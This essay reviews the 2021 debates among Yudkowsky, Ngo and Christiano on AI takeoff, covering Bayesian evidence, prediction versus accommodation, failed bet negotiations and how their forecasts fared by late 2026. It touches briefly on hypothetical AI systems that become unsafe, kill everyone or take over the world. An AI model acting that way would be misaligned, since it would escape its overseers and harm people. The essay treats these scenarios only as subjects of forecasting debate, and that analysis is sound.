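Suppose a listener gives a 20 percent chance to a strong theory that hard training reliably produces minds that plan and weigh outcomes, and 80 percent to a rival theory that it produces bundles of habits, only some of which look like planning. The listener then considers the fact that people look for ways around regulations that cost them money. The strong theory makes this, say, 95 percent likely. The rival makes it 90 percent likely, since human habits would very likely include this one. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.06, so the listener's confidence in the strong theory rises from 20 percent to 21.

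Now suppose that some odd result has a 90 percent chance under the strong theory and only a 5 percent chance under the rival, a ratio of 18. If the result occurs, the odds become 18 to 4, and the listener's confidence rises to 82 percent. It would take more than fifty independent facts of the first kind to have the same effect, and everyday facts about people wanting things are not independent.

However, the formula doesn't take into account when a fact became known. This helps Yudkowsky, because an old fact can be strong evidence if the rival theory makes it surprising. Suppose that without evolution, organisms would be equally likely to want any of a hundred things. Then the fact that they enjoy sex favours evolution by nearly a hundred to one, even though everybody has always known it.

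Yudkowsky and Ngo may have been comparing the theory with different alternatives. Yudkowsky asked what people would be like if hard optimisation did not produce planners. Ngo already accepted that humans plan, but doubted that one could learn much from the theory about the AIs that would come first. Familiar facts about humans are good evidence against the alternative Yudkowsky had in mind, but they are almost useless for settling Ngo's doubt.

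Ngo worried that hindsight distorts the numbers people put into the formula. Someone who knows about the Moon landings may feel that the theory always made them likely, but it is hard to say what probability the same person would have given them after seeing only some apes on the savanna. If that probability would have been 5 percent and hindsight raises it to 90, the evidence looks eighteen times stronger than it is. Writing a prediction down beforehand avoids this problem.

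### Theories that can fit too much

Hindsight is a bigger problem when people can adjust a theory after seeing the facts. Expected utility theory leaves a lot of room for adjustment because it doesn't specify what an agent values.

Suppose someone chooses between each pair of three fruits. With three pairs, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of choices. Six of these fit a ranking from best to worst, and the other two are circular, like the fruit trader's preferences. A person who chose by tossing coins would fit the theory three times out of four. If someone applying the theory may also redescribe the options, so that a pear after refusing a plum counts as a different option from an ordinary pear, even the circular choices fit and the theory rules out nothing.

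The claim that a person picks whichever option they value more is much more demanding when the values must stay fixed over many choices. Ten fruits make 45 pairs, and someone who chose from each pair by tossing a coin would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million tries.

Bayes' rule penalises flexible theories if people apply it honestly. A theory that could fit all eight patterns equally well gave each a probability of only one in eight. Someone who sees the result, picks the values that match and treats the match as something the theory had predicted all along overstates the evidence eightfold.

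Later in the same session, Yudkowsky and Ngo drew different lessons from Covid-19. Each lesson fitted part of the pandemic, but neither man claimed to have used his to predict it. Yudkowsky pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, which had banned hospitals from using their own tests, and suggested that governments would respond to AGI with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", in some specific way that nobody could predict. Ngo offered another possible lesson, that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of large harms. Yudkowsky objected that this didn't fit the ban on tests, or the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Ngo asked what could have led them to forecast the severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them. Ngo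 said his own lesson wasn't what he mainly expected either, and that he had offered it to show that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretations.

### What philosophers of science say

Philosophers have argued about these questions since the nineteenth century. They contrast prediction with *accommodation*, which means building a theory to fit facts one already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason is what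 makes the hypothesis stronger.

Ngo's complaint is closer to Karl Popper's. Popper distrusted Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis because their supporters could explain anything that happened. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, made specific predictions that could have turned out false.

Many philosophers now take a position between these, called weak predictivism. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes it as widely accepted. On this view, a successful prediction carries no special weight of its own, but it is a sign of something else that makes the theory more credible. Philosophers disagree about what it is a sign of, and two of their answers are relevant to the 2021 debate.

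Patrick Maher argues that a successful prediction shows the forecaster has a reliable method. Suppose one person watches 99 coin tosses, then presents a theory that lists all of them and adds heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down the same list before the first toss and gets all 99 right. The theories are identical, but most people would trust only the second person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so it is far more likely that this person knows something. Ngo wanted similar evidence from Yudkowsky. In the comments under the published log, he said that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions, but that observers who didn't have time to absorb them needed some evidence that those intuitions tracked reality.

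Hitchcock and Sober gave the second answer in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They suggested that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means matching the accidental errors in the data as well as the real pattern. Suppose a student hangs ten different weights from a spring and measures its length each time, with small errors. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, while a straight line will miss most of them slightly. The line will usually give a better prediction of the spring's length with an eleventh weight. A student who chose the line for its simplicity has guarded against overfitting, even though they collected all the data before choosing it.

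Yudkowsky could claim this protection because he repeatedly insisted that the theory was very simple, and a theory that simple has few numbers to adjust. At one point he reduced it to people wanting things, wanting some more than others, and expecting things to happen when they act. But someone applying the theory still has to decide what counts as wanting and which behaviour to include, and its simplicity doesn't limit those choices.

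Apollo is a better example for Yudkowsky than Ngo allowed. Many philosophers now ask whether a theorist used a fact to build the theory, rather than whether the fact was already known. Astronomers knew about the oddities in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but general relativity usually gets credit for predicting them because Einstein supposedly didn't design it to fit them. Nobody designed expected utility theory to explain Moon landings either. However, Yudkowsky used the landings to support his broader claim that a simple pattern can carry over to new situations, and he already knew about Apollo when he formulated that claim.

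Einstein also came up when Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's own standard in *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*. In Shimi's reading, deep knowledge is a compressed explanation of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right. It lets people rule out most possibilities before doing any experiments, as Yudkowsky believed Einstein had done. One commenter objected that Einstein had spent over a year on a mistaken approach, and that its failure to match Mercury's orbit helped him abandon it. The commenter added that physicists easily get a lot of data like that, while AI safety researchers don't. Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky probably overstated the case, but thought Einstein's achievement was to narrow millions of possible theories down to so few that a few numbers were enough to decide among them.

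Another complaint under the same post was that Yudkowsky's side of the debates amounted to "Trust me". Shimi replied that people could check, though it took a lot of work. They could identify the successful hypotheses Yudkowsky was compressing, try to derive them again from his explanation, and then see whether the explanation ruled out many possibilities on other problems. The last step would produce something close to the evidence Ngo was asking for.

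### Bacteria and the burden of proof

In the comments under the log, John Wentworth made a more concrete prediction than any in the debate. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shared Yudkowsky's sense that some theories generalise unusually well. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A. If it ran both reactions at once, it would burn energy and end up where it started, much like the fruit trader losing pennies, so Wentworth expected it to suppress one of them. Utility theory extends this to any number of chemicals. It predicts that at any moment an observer can assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Wentworth had seen no experimental results on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

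He expected exceptions and thought they would be useful. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly to a signal. If a cell seemed to waste resources, biologists should look for a useful function they hadn't noticed. The theory would then help them find hidden structure in organisms.

Shimi worried that this left no way to show the theory wrong, since a failed prediction would just be treated as a discovery. He compared the situation to the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers had proved that certain types of argument could never settle it, which made bad attempts much easier to reject. Shimi wanted Yudkowsky and Wentworth to make their reasoning explicit enough for others to test it in a similar way. Wentworth answered that the fallback was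 itself a prediction. If biologists examined an anomaly and found nothing new going on, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

The history of astronomy supports both of them. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury but found no planet, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. But Newton's theory predicted each planet's position precisely, so anyone could tell when such an explanation had failed. Utility theory is less precise about what a cell gains from an apparently wasteful reaction, so a biologist who finds no benefit can always keep looking.

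Ngo called the bacteria a very useful example and thought that collecting more such examples was one of the most promising ways to close the gap. Even so, a successful prediction about bacteria might not tell him much about AI, because anyone who believes that natural selection removes waste would expect roughly the same result. Wentworth also distinguished expected utility from consequentialism. He thought a system could have coherent values without planning for outcomes, and a planner with plenty of resources could get by despite being quite incoherent.

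Another commenter, dxu, objected that the critics had never said where they thought expected utility theory would fail, or why a lack of successful predictions would point to that failure. To dxu, asking for a track record looked like a way to skip the actual argument. Dxu thought that anyone who doubted the comparison between evolution and AI training should name an important difference between them and show that it undermined the conclusion.

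Ngo accepted the description but not the criticism. He thought most theories that try to unify many fields are too vague even to be wrong, so asking where they fail is premature. For example, he wouldn't know where to start if someone asked him how fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy. He called this comparison exaggerated, because he thought consequentialism captured something important. But he also thought dxu had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since by the same rule he would have to accept deep theories linking AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic until he had refuted each one.

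A third commenter suggested that bad grand theories quickly run into counterexamples. For instance, an AI that killed everyone would not look like the next stage of capitalism. Ngo answered that a believer could call such an AI the latest example of capitalism becoming more destructive. The commenter replied that you know a real counterexample when you see it, but admitted that a crackpot would say the same.

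Ngo was right that a listener can't refute a theory without knowing what it rules out. But dxu's question would have helped the debate, because a test has to distinguish between two views and Ngo had described only one of them clearly.

### The one prediction Yudkowsky made

Researchers have since been able to check part of the prediction Yudkowsky offered Ngo. He said that a large network trained to solve many new problems would tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible courses of events, then roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

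*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that a utility function described language models' choices between outcomes more accurately as the models got larger. Circular preferences also became rarer, with a probability below 1 percent in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same approach to seven newer models, using choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. It fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and these correctly predicted, on average, 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

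It is less clear whether these utilities guide the models' behaviour, and the second paper found a gap between the two. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that coherence should be tested by whether values extend to new cases, not by fitting a function to a fixed set of stated preferences. It arranged sets of statements in tiers and checked whether a model's preference rose with each tier. The smallest model scored 58.2 percent when it reasoned before answering. Of two larger versions that answered without reasoning, the smaller scored 54.1 percent and the larger 41.3 percent.

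Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about how models choose when asked. These questionnaires provide little evidence about the rest of his prediction, which concerned how an AI divides resources between its plans. The results also don't distinguish his theory very well from its rivals. Language models learn from human writing, and people mostly have consistent preferences about such things, so someone who thought the models were only imitating people would have expected much the same results.

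### The charge of selective rigour

Near the end of the 14 September session, Ngo asked for Yudkowsky's biggest disagreement with Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", which argued for a gradual transition. Yudkowsky gave one, then wondered whether Ngo had ever thought to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. He said that much of the essay explained why readers should not expect those theories to account even for the known pace of human evolution, and that by Ngo's standards this should have been worse than retrodicting a few facts. He disliked some criticisms of this kind, he said, because people seemed to make them only on "incredibly selective occasions".

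Ngo didn't answer the charge in the session. It was partly fair, since that morning he had called Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before takeoff "pretty strong" without asking about their record of predictions. But Ngo used them mainly to justify being uncertain, while Yudkowsky put the chance of being saved by a miracle below 10 percent. If neither theory has a good record, people should be less confident in both, which supports Ngo's position more than Yudkowsky's. It doesn't support Ngo's hope of years with manageable AI, which was also untested.

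Ngo hadn't changed his mind much by the end of the session, though he expected his views to shift somewhat after thinking it over. He was unsure what would resolve the remaining disagreement. He was surprised that much of it had come to depend on takeoff speeds, and he suggested that Yudkowsky write a longer reply to Christiano's essay.

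## The search for near-term predictions on which the sides differed

Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds gave the debaters a reason to look for a test. He wrote that people mainly disagree about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, and that on his view AI changes the world sooner. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual takeoff usually think the big changes are further away from 2021, and "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Still, if they expected such different transitions, it seemed that they should also expect different things from the next few years. They spent many hours in the autumn of 2021 looking for a checkable difference and ended up with one small bet.

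They also disagreed about what this failure showed. Christiano thought that anyone with unusual beliefs about how AI development will end should also have some unusual beliefs about what happens before then. Yudkowsky thought a person could know roughly where AI was heading without knowing anything special about how it would get there.

### Christiano's offer to bet on anything

The quarrel began with a past event, the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky often said that AlphaGo had surprised people who expected gradual progress, and on 21 September he and Christiano tried to work out how surprising it had been. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, a successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012,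 a gain that would have taken 16 years at the usual rate but took about five. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was five years ahead of schedule, after allowing for faster hardware and other factors, and then raised this to ten. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked the measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

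Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted. In a 1988 book, Moravec wrote that supercomputers costing $10 million would have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and that personal computers costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano thought Moravec had meant 2030 or later, which would make him one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. They still disagreed after both had consulted the book.

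Christiano wanted to avoid such arguments by betting on the future. He told Yudkowsky to pick any quantity or any yes-or-no question. His own suggestions included the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, wages in various industries, and the price of computing. In comments on LessWrong that autumn, he predicted that Yudkowsky would overestimate how often measurable trends break and misjudge which fields a break would be surprising in. He also expected Yudkowsky to be too unsure that AI's profits would come from areas that were already nearly as profitable, and too unsure that spending on AI would keep growing. Finally, he thought Yudkowsky would exaggerate DeepMind's lead and expect powerful AI too soon.

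Yudkowsky dismissed gradualist reasoning because he thought it had a bad record, and Christiano wanted him to either bet on that claim or drop it. If gradualist reasoning made bad predictions, Yudkowsky should have been able to name a future event it would get wrong and win a bet against Christiano. If the two ways of reasoning agreed about everything before the end, neither could have the better record, and Yudkowsky would have to criticise the arguments themselves. Ngo had asked a week earlier what expected utility theory predicted, but Christiano's challenge was harder to avoid because Yudkowsky had brought up track records himself.

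### Why each proposed bet fell through

Yudkowsky answered that they both forecast the near future by extending trends. Christiano expected the trends to continue smoothly until they transformed the world, while Yudkowsky expected business as usual followed by a sudden end. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days," he said. He suggested that Christiano write up his view of the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed with any of it, they would have something to bet on, and if not, Christiano could still earn credit for being right. Christiano said most of their disagreements were too modest to produce bold predictions, and that he had already offered plenty of questions.

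Yudkowsky and Christiano did try to find a near-term prediction on which they differed. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it, as had happened with Go compared with chess. Christiano was keen and proposed measuring how long AI took to get from the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000-a-year one. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the data and find that the times were getting shorter. He would then say that he had predicted this, and Christiano would say that he was happy to extend that trend too.

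Ajeya Cotra suggested betting on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, or on a basket of several benchmarks. Christiano would predict scores from the size of the models, and Yudkowsky would bet that more of them would rise above the trend than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he also expected trends to continue on benchmarks that already had two years of results. He thought researchers would tune their systems to whatever the benchmark measured, and that the real surprises would come where nobody was measuring. He wanted cheap insurance against upward breaks, which he thought someone who believed in smooth progress should be willing to sell, but he expected Christiano to insist on the market price. Christiano said he would probably sell options on sharp rises in the stock market at better than market odds. This confused Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano expected an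 economic boom, and they never agreed on terms.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried working from Christiano's forecast that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that could not happen before the four-year doubling. Christiano suggested fully automated construction of fully automated factories, but guessed that Yudkowsky would find this too obvious to bet on, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he did. In a later exchange, Christiano gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, which would make the economy at least 46 percent larger. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet against this before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

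The basket was the most promising of these ideas, because Yudkowsky would not have had to say which trend would break. Suppose there are ten unrelated benchmarks, and Christiano gives each a 10 percent chance of jumping above its trend within three years, while Yudkowsky gives each 25 percent. The chance that at least four jump is about 1.3 percent on Christiano's numbers and 22 percent on Yudkowsky's, so that result would favour Yudkowsky by about 17 to 1. If none jumped, the result would favour Christiano by about 6 to 1. Real benchmarks tend to move together, which would make the evidence weaker in both cases but still useful.

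Cotra and Christiano both made this point, and Christiano said that any way of counting upward breaks would give them a bet. Yudkowsky accepted it in principle but expected that he and Christiano would both look up how often trends had broken recently and arrive at the same number. When Christiano said he liked betting on numbers, Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers." This is the weakest part of his case, because if the world is more jagged than gradualists believe, he should have expected more breaks than Christiano did. If he expected the same number, he had little reason to say that reality kept surprising gradualists.

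The two sides could also have bet on the accuracy of superforecasters. Yudkowsky usually deferred to them, and had done so when they gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol. Christiano said he would bet against them on machine learning, but nobody found a specific question. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This supports Christiano's belief that a specialist could beat the superforecasters, although it doesn't show which side he would have taken on any particular question.

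### Signs of living in the other person's world

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky made more progress later that week, when Yudkowsky suggested working backwards from the end. He and Christiano would each name events that his own view allowed but that would make him suspect he was living in the other's world. They called these worlds the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on one model would feel a little like the "Paulverse", the world as Christiano's views described it, and that spending $10 trillion would feel much more like it. Salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary, fairly good programmers would also feel like the Paulverse. Christiano would suspect he was in the "Eliezerverse", the world as Yudkowsky's views described it, if AI could fully replace human programmers but companies were investing little in improving it, or if AI could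 run a factory that built more factories but had little economic effect.

They also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7 percent a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90 percent. But Yudkowsky was confident only that rapid growth would not come first. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 percent if AGI was relatively far off, and 40 percent if it was about five years away, since people might not get around to proving it.

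Their best lead was the question of how much a single clever idea could improve AI. Christiano said he would be surprised if an innovation by a small group helped more than a fourfold increase in computing power would, at least in a crowded field. Yudkowsky asked about transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano checked the original paper and found that it claimed computing savings of about 10 times for translating English into French and 100 times for English into German. He was surprised, and counted this as evidence against his view. He added that if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory by a factor of ten on translation the following year, that would be "a significant strike against Paul".

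This prediction included a number, but it tested the two sides unequally. Yudkowsky's view allowed such jumps without requiring them, so a year with no jump would hardly count against it. He also doubted that laboratories would publish the figures needed to judge the prediction. He said it would favour his side if GPT-style systems stalled until someone invented a new architecture, but he wouldn't explain which inventions would count, partly because he didn't want to help anyone build AGI.

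### A test that arrived during the argument

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that refuted Christiano. EfficientZero, a new program, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. At face value that was a 2,000-fold improvement, although Yudkowsky warned that MuZero seemed to have reached a higher standard. The writer Gwern soon estimated the real improvement at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again, which was not a dramatic break. He also suspected that DeepMind hadn't been trying very hard at this task. A source at DeepMind more or less confirmed this, and the company published similar results almost immediately.

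Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the discussion hadn't stopped once the estimate fell to four, and Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. Later that month Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence for Christiano's view. He explained that a large jump could have happened under his own model but shouldn't have under Christiano's, and that it mostly hadn't.

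So the two views differed at least slightly about ordinary events. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win by collecting surprises while ignoring the times when nothing surprising happened, but nobody was counting both in 2021. Suppose Christiano gives each new result a 10 percent chance of being a big jump and Yudkowsky gives it 20 percent. A jump doubles the odds that Yudkowsky is right, and each result without a jump divides them by 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), so it takes about six such results to cancel one jump.

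The only formal bet came out of the same weeks. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025 at 8 percent, against Yudkowsky's 16 percent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it in July 2025, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. Both solved the same five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) called no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano conceded, which by his own terms gave Yudkowsky one bit of credit (a doubling of the odds in his favour). But he had warned in advance that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth, and that the two had found no disagreement on more informative questions.

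### Whether the destination is easier to predict than the route

In 2023 the alignment researcher Alex Turner complained on LessWrong that people rarely bet on existential risk from AI. Turner had tried to agree on a bet with Soares and failed, and thought Christiano had got almost nothing out of Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger called this an unfair summary. He argued that Yudkowsky had never claimed to foresee the details, just as someone might use physics to predict that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Christiano was the one who expected smooth progress, so Bensinger thought it made sense for him to list many concrete predictions and for Yudkowsky to bet weakly against the whole list.

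Turner replied that this confirmed the complaint. If Yudkowsky's view led to no unusual predictions about the near future, it didn't constrain what he expected to see. Turner's own beliefs did constrain what Turner expected. For example, an experiment once destroyed Turner's confidence in shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values, until it turned out that Turner had read the data the wrong way round. Turner also thought Bensinger's version of the bet was one-sided, because Christiano would take all the risks and Yudkowsky would judge him by a private standard.

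Turner would have preferred a formal proposal that gave both men a Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, so someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Yudkowsky could have taken part by giving less extreme probabilities than Christiano, and he would have scored better if the world was as unpredictable as he thought.

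Bensinger was right that people can predict an outcome without being able to predict the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will melt, but not what shape it will be in five minutes. However, people trust this prediction because they have seen ice melt before, and nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence. The lack of distinctive near-term predictions therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it means his confidence has to rest entirely on other arguments. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky also expected progress to get choppier as superintelligence approached, which is a claim about the path that people could test.

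### The textbook test

On 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could become good at science before it had much general intelligence. Ngo argued that even a "village idiot" is generally intelligent and has nearly the same kind of brain as Einstein. He said that if narrow AI could do research better than the village idiot, it would be a strange coincidence for its abilities to reach their limit in the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that the limit was probably below the village idiot's level. Ngo called this "a strong prediction" and tried to design an experiment to test it.

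He began by suggesting that GPT-3, with the right prompt, could say something about advanced science that was interesting and not complete nonsense, which a village idiot would find very hard. Yudkowsky doubted that the person would find it so hard, especially with some training. He also thought "village idiot" suggested someone with brain damage, so they switched to a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, whom Yudkowsky considered far ahead of GPT-3.

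Ngo then asked what a person at the 10th percentile could do that GPT-3 couldn't. Yudkowsky suggested making sense, or inventing a handaxe without having seen one. Ngo doubted that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes, and proposed comparing how well the two could talk about a complex abstract topic. But Yudkowsky didn't think talking well had much to do with science. He said universities already produced enormous numbers of plausible papers without much real progress.

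Yudkowsky said that with enough money and training, a person could learn to write better nonsense than GPT-3 about a narrow subject. Ngo thought they could test this by having someone read one introductory economics textbook, then giving that person and GPT-3 a quiz on it. Yudkowsky objected that this was far too little training. He had imagined someone spending a year with an editor, learning to rearrange sentences about economics until they sounded like arguments.

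Ngo asked what share of people would beat GPT-3 after a month with the textbook, offering 0.5, 5 or 50 percent. Yudkowsky shrugged off the question, saying that no human could pass for a calculator after reading an arithmetic textbook either. Ngo explained that the person only had to give better answers, not imitate GPT-3, and gave sample questions about the meaning of inflation, the effect of printing money on it, and how a larger supply changes a price. Yudkowsky said the comparison was still unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He said the person should instead read 1,000 arguments about inflation on the discussion site Reddit, write some of their own, and have someone judge whether they sounded real.

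By then Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about how to match the training, although Yudkowsky didn't think the result mattered. He accepted that GPT-3 could be superhuman at rearranging sentences about economics, just as a calculator is at arithmetic. So Ngo proposed a harder test, in which a later GPT would debate a professor of economics and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would have to be new or could be ones it had read on the internet. Ngo said they could come from the internet, because he thought new points would be very hard to verify and most professors might not have made any. Yudkowsky replied that a system could then pass without being able to do science. Good reviews for a scientific paper wouldn't have impressed him either, because he said three MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated nonsense.

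Ngo said this position was reasonable but made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently. The experiments he could run didn't measure what Yudkowsky cared about, and in 2021 they had no good way to verify that an AI had made an original contribution. Unsolved mathematical problems would have met both requirements, since a proof of one would be new and other people could check it.

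### How the 2021 forecasts have fared

The logs contain several informal forecasts that people can now compare with events, although few of the speakers intended them as bets.

| Question | What they said in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companions or self-driving cars | Christiano would be surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion; Yudkowsky expected the chatbots to reach $1 billion before cars could drive freely | Self-driving is far below $10 billion; the chatbot figure depends on what counts | Possibly Yudkowsky |
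| Machine translation | Christiano expected very good real-time translation by 2024; Yudkowsky also thought it was within reach | Good, cheap and widely available | Neither |
| GPT-5 writing correct science papers | Yudkowsky thought it unlikely for a larger GPT-3, and surprising by any shallow method within five years | AI produces correct, original mathematics, but GPT-5 was more than a larger GPT-3 | Slightly against Yudkowsky |
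| Mathematics before science | Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought mathematics needed shallower thinking | Mathematics is well ahead | Neither |
| Riemann hypothesis before 7 percent world growth | Christiano said 33 percent; Yudkowsky gave 40 to 65 percent to a proof before the end of the world | Proved with AI, without rapid growth | Slightly Yudkowsky |
| Time with economically powerful AI | Christiano expected years; Yudkowsky thought there might be two years, three months or none | AI companies earn a lot, but GDP has barely changed | Neither yet |

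At $20 a ride, self-driving taxis would need almost ten million rides a week to earn $10 billion a year, and no company is close to that. Revenue from romantic chatbots is harder to measure, because many people use general-purpose chatbots for companionship. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. If 1 percent of that came from people paying for a companion, Yudkowsky would be right about the $1 billion. But Christiano probably had dedicated products in mind, and the two never agreed on a definition.

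Christiano's median forecast was that machine translation in 2024 would be about as good as the work of a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible, and would cost around one cent a word. He thought Google would probably have a large lead. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a general-purpose chatbot interpreting a live conversation, and by then such models could translate text for far less than a cent a word. So he was about right on quality but too high on price, and Google had serious competition. These results don't favor either side, because Yudkowsky had also expected good translation and accepted that it might be unprofitable. It would have been more useful to know whether one laboratory beat the others with a tenth of the computing power, but as Yudkowsky feared, outsiders can't easily tell. Anthropic (December 2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,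 said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

Yudkowsky used "GPT-5" to mean GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. The real GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, so his narrow prediction never got a proper test. His wider prediction, which did get one, was about whether people could use shallow methods in any way at all to write correct science papers within five years. That would have surprised him, though he couldn't rule out a scientist who had "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour".

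On 8 September 2026, four weeks before those five years were up, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. The result is correct and new, so it meets the standard Yudkowsky set when Ngo proposed the debate with a professor. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

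It is unclear whether the agents' thinking was shallow. If it was, Yudkowsky was wrong about what shallow thinking can do. He could reply that training had produced deep thinking, which he had said was the more likely explanation if AI ever wrote such papers. But he also expected such a system to be already unsafe. Ngo's hope that AI could become very good at research before it became the kind of system that takes over the world has therefore held up so far, at least in mathematics.

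Mathematics has changed quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. AI is also contributing to other sciences, but less decisively. CNN (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, though its function was still unknown and another team said it had already found the system. Ngo had predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, and Yudkowsky had the same feeling, so the fact that mathematics advanced before other sciences doesn't help to choose between their views.

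The speed may be more informative, since going from four problems in a record year to 32 in six months is a sixteenfold increase in the annual rate. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass through the human range ever faster in one field after another. Christiano could answer that he had predicted smooth progress only where many people were already investing heavily, and that few had invested in proving theorems. He had said this about mathematics before the results came in.

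The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case in which the two sides' probabilities can be compared. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026, when the world economy was growing far more slowly than 7 percent a year. Christiano had given a one-in-three chance to a proof arriving before growth that fast. Yudkowsky had given 40 to 65 percent to a slightly different event, a proof before the end of the world, but he thought rapid growth was unlikely to come first. If his numbers also apply to Christiano's event, the result favours him by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. That is about the most he could have gained from the Olympiad result, and the two shouldn't count as independent successes because both reflect the same rapid progress in mathematics.

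The economy matters most to the dispute, and both views still fit the economic evidence. Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the stock market boom included. He described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". Yudkowsky had said that AI would have little effect on GDP until it could bypass the human economy altogether. He expected companies to settle for easy profits in lightly regulated businesses, because the law would still keep AI from building houses. But Christiano didn't expect rapid growth this early either, and AI companies' revenue fits his belief that useful AI would attract huge investment before it became dangerous.

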